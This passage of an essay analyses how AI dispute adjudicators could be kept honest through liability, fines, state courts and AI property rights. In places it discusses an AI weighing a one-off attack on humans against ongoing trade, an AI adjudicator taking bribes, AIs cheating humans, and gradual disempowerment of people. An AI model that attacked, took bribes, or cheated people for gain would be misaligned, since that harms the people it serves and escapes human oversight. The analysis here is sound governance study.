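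Once one operator dominates, a freelancer may have to accept its rulings or give up most of her work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that delegating to AI can reduce people's influence if they come to depend on a system and lose any practical way to contest or replace it. Letting users take their records to a rival would help, because a freelancer with 200 completed jobs could then leave without losing her track record.

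Competition also rewards favouritism if a marketplace chooses the operator. Ten operators competing for the marketplace's business might favour its biggest clients more than a monopolist would.

Price competition can weaken human checks too. An operator that pays arbitrators to rehear a sample of its cases has to charge more than one that doesn't, and users cannot easily see what they get for the money.

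### Liability

Liability lets a victim recover her loss, whereas a damaged reputation only punishes the operator. But as Leibo and colleagues point out, an AI's owner may escape liability by arguing that it neither controlled nor foresaw the particular decision. A statute could rule out that defense by making the operator liable regardless of fault.

An operator should be strictly liable for acts that have little to do with the merits of a case, such as hiding a conflict of interest, secretly changing the adjudicator's instructions or destroying records, but not for every wrong decision. Judges are shielded from lawsuits partly because a judge who fears being sued may favour the side more likely to sue. An operator that had to pay for each error would likewise have more to fear from a client with a legal department than from a freelancer who is owed $500.

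Users cannot sue an operator that nobody can find. In maritime law, when a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues propose treating ownerless AI agents the same way.

The comparison works better for an agent's money than for its software. A ship is valuable because there is only one of it, but anyone can copy a program. Leibo and colleagues therefore also suggest requiring AI agents to register before doing business, so that a court can revoke the registration. The companies that supply their models would then refuse to serve an unregistered agent. That could stop an adjudicator that rents its model from a large supplier, but not one that runs a downloaded model on its own computers.

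### Can a fine deter a model?

Reputation, bonds, competition and liability all give the operator reasons to be honest, because it keeps the profit and pays the fines. The AI model that decided the case usually has no money and may retain no memory of the case. A fine changes what the model does only if the operator responds by retraining it, replacing it or rewriting its instructions.

Even then, the operator may not know which part to fix. One company may have built the model, another trained it further, and a third supplied the data. Leibo and colleagues compare this to the familiar machine-learning problem of working out which part of a large system caused a mistake. An honest operator can also run a model with a bias it cannot detect. A fine gives the operator a reason to look for the bias but does not make the bias easier to find.

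Future AI systems might respond to penalties directly. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider systems that are at least as capable as people and pursue their own goals over long periods. They argue that threats cannot deter such an AI if it has no rights, because it has nothing to lose and already expects its owner to switch it off or reprogram it. If it could own property and make contracts, a court could take its money or bar it from some kinds of business, as courts do with companies.

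Deterring an AI with fines makes sense if it trades, but it is a poor way to keep an AI judge honest. An adjudicator that wants money enough to fear a fine also wants it enough to take a bribe, and the bribe may be more certain than the fine. It would be safer to use an adjudicator that wants nothing the parties can offer, and to impose the financial penalties on its operator. Withdrawing a faulty model stops it from deciding more cases, whether or not it cares about being withdrawn.

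### A state that can overrule

Courts can restrain an operator whose own interests do not keep it honest. According to Milgrom and colleagues, states eventually took over from the private judges. A state can seize a merchant's goods or jail him, so merchants no longer need to pay for a record check before every deal.

States may have mattered much earlier than that. In *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2012) find that public institutions, not private judges, enforced contracts at the fairs. The model's mathematics does not depend on this dispute, but if they are right, the best-known example of merchants managing without a state in fact relied on one. Even Milgrom and colleagues say that the fairs controlled who could enter and leave, and locked up merchants caught cheating. The fairs are therefore weak evidence that AI operators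 can regulate themselves.

The state also needs a reason to take the freelancer's side. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions have served people partly because the institutions needed them. States needed workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, so they had reason to educate people and extend political rights. Even a dictator had to worry that the police might refuse to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than voting and lawsuits, though those matter too, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

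AI could remove a government's dependence on its people without anyone seizing power. If AI does most of the work, a government can raise its revenue from AI profits. If AI also staffs the police and the courts, fewer people are in a position to refuse an unjust order. Each step may look sensible, since automation costs less and works faster. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them. They also expect legal rules and rulings that people can no longer follow without AI help.

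They also doubt that one institution would correct another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and support the people those companies put out of work. Those people would depend on the government for their income, while the government would no longer depend on their taxes. The same could happen with disputes. Relying on state courts to correct private AI adjudicators makes people safer only as long as the courts still answer to them.

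The argument is persuasive about incentives but less persuasive about how quickly institutions would respond to them. Norway earns a lot from oil and still has the free elections and independent courts it had before it found the oil. Courts also protect children and pensioners, who pay little tax on wages and do no military service. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the state still depends on these people's relatives and on voters, and that Norway still needs people to run its government. Both answers are fair, but the examples suggest that good institutions can outlast some of the conditions that produced them.

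The forecast also depends on AI continuing to improve and to replace people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress while people gradually lose power. A dispute service could face the problem even if the whole forecast doesn't come true, because an operator's human users may become a small part of its business long before anything similar happens to a state.

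### Would AI users want honest enforcement?

Salib and Goldstein are more hopeful, arguing that AIs would have their own reasons to want reliable contracts. They start from a deal like the merchants'. A buyer and a seller who cannot trust each other do not trade, and each ends up with 1, but if a court will enforce their contract, they trade and each ends up with 3. An AI that needs computing power and can offer a new vaccine in exchange gains from such a court as much as the people it deals with.

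They use this to explain why a powerful AI might prefer trade to conquest. In their model, attacking an unsuspecting opponent brings 5,000 once and ends all trade, while each honest exchange brings 3. After 1,667 exchanges, trade has earned more than an attack would. The courts only have to enforce small contracts. A single large promise not to attack would be worthless, since the winner of a war between humans and AIs could not be sued for starting it.

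Patience matters here as much as it did for the merchants. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges. But at a discount factor of 0.9 per exchange, even endless trade is worth only 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Trade is worth more than 5,000 only if the factor is above 0.9994. An AI that values next year's earnings at 90% of this year's would pass that threshold if it traded daily, but not if it traded weekly. The payoffs are invented, so the exact threshold is not meaningful, but it shows that the argument works only if trade is very frequent or the AIs are very patient.

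It also needs humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they might, even if AIs were better at everything. Suppose an AI can earn $1,000 an hour doing research. It would lose money by spending that time maintaining its own servers if a person would maintain them for $30 an hour. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if AIs have so much computing power that doing one task never keeps them from doing another, or if people use up energy that AIs value more than human work.

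Even if AIs want reliable contracts, they may not want them for everyone. An AI that hires people has some reason to want a court that will rule against it, because otherwise everyone it hired would demand payment in advance. This is probably the best reason to expect AIs to support humans' rights, but its strength depends on how much AIs trade with people. If people bring in 5% of the business, AIs lose little when people stop signing contracts.

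Guive Assadi argues more broadly, in the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), that AIs that relied on the property system would not steal from humans, because stealing would undermine a system that was extremely valuable to them. He says his proposal differs from Salib and Goldstein's, which envisages AIs that still want to employ humans, for instance to maintain data centres. If he is right, people could be safe even when nobody needs their work.

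His argument depends on whether cheating humans would make AIs feel less secure. It might if AIs took it as a sign that the enforcer would cheat anyone who became weak, since any AI may one day face a stronger one. But legal systems have often protected one group's property while taking another's. The Portuguese Inquisition, an example Salib and Goldstein mention, seized the wealth of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese because they could not recover a loan once the borrower was in prison. That damage spread through debts and trade, so the damage from cheating humans might not spread far among AIs if they seldom lent to people or bought from them.

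A shared interest may also fail to make any one AI user act. Each might prefer an operator that treats everyone fairly, but a user that left a cheap and reliable one over a stranger's $500 would lose money and achieve little alone. In the model by Milgrom and colleagues, merchants punish cheats because each of them gains by it, not out of concern for the victim. An AI user would need a similar private reason to leave.

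Researchers could start testing now whether AI agents will leave an operator that cheats humans but treats AIs fairly. They could give agents money to spend and a choice between such an operator, with its record made public, and a fairer one that might charge slightly more. Some agents could have no instructions about human welfare, and others could have varying instructions. The results would be weak evidence about the far more independent AIs that Salib and Goldstein have in mind, but they would show what today's agents do without being told.

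Hiding which party is human from everyone who influences a ruling would be safer than relying on AI users' goodwill. An operator could not then cheat humans without also cheating some of its AI users, and in the example it would again risk losing 900 instead of 45. This would be difficult, because writing style, the size of a claim or a bank account could give a person away. Identity checks would make it harder still. Leibo and colleagues discuss credentials that prove someone is human, which could stop a sanctioned AI from posing as a person. A separate registrar would have to check those credentials and keep them out of the case file.
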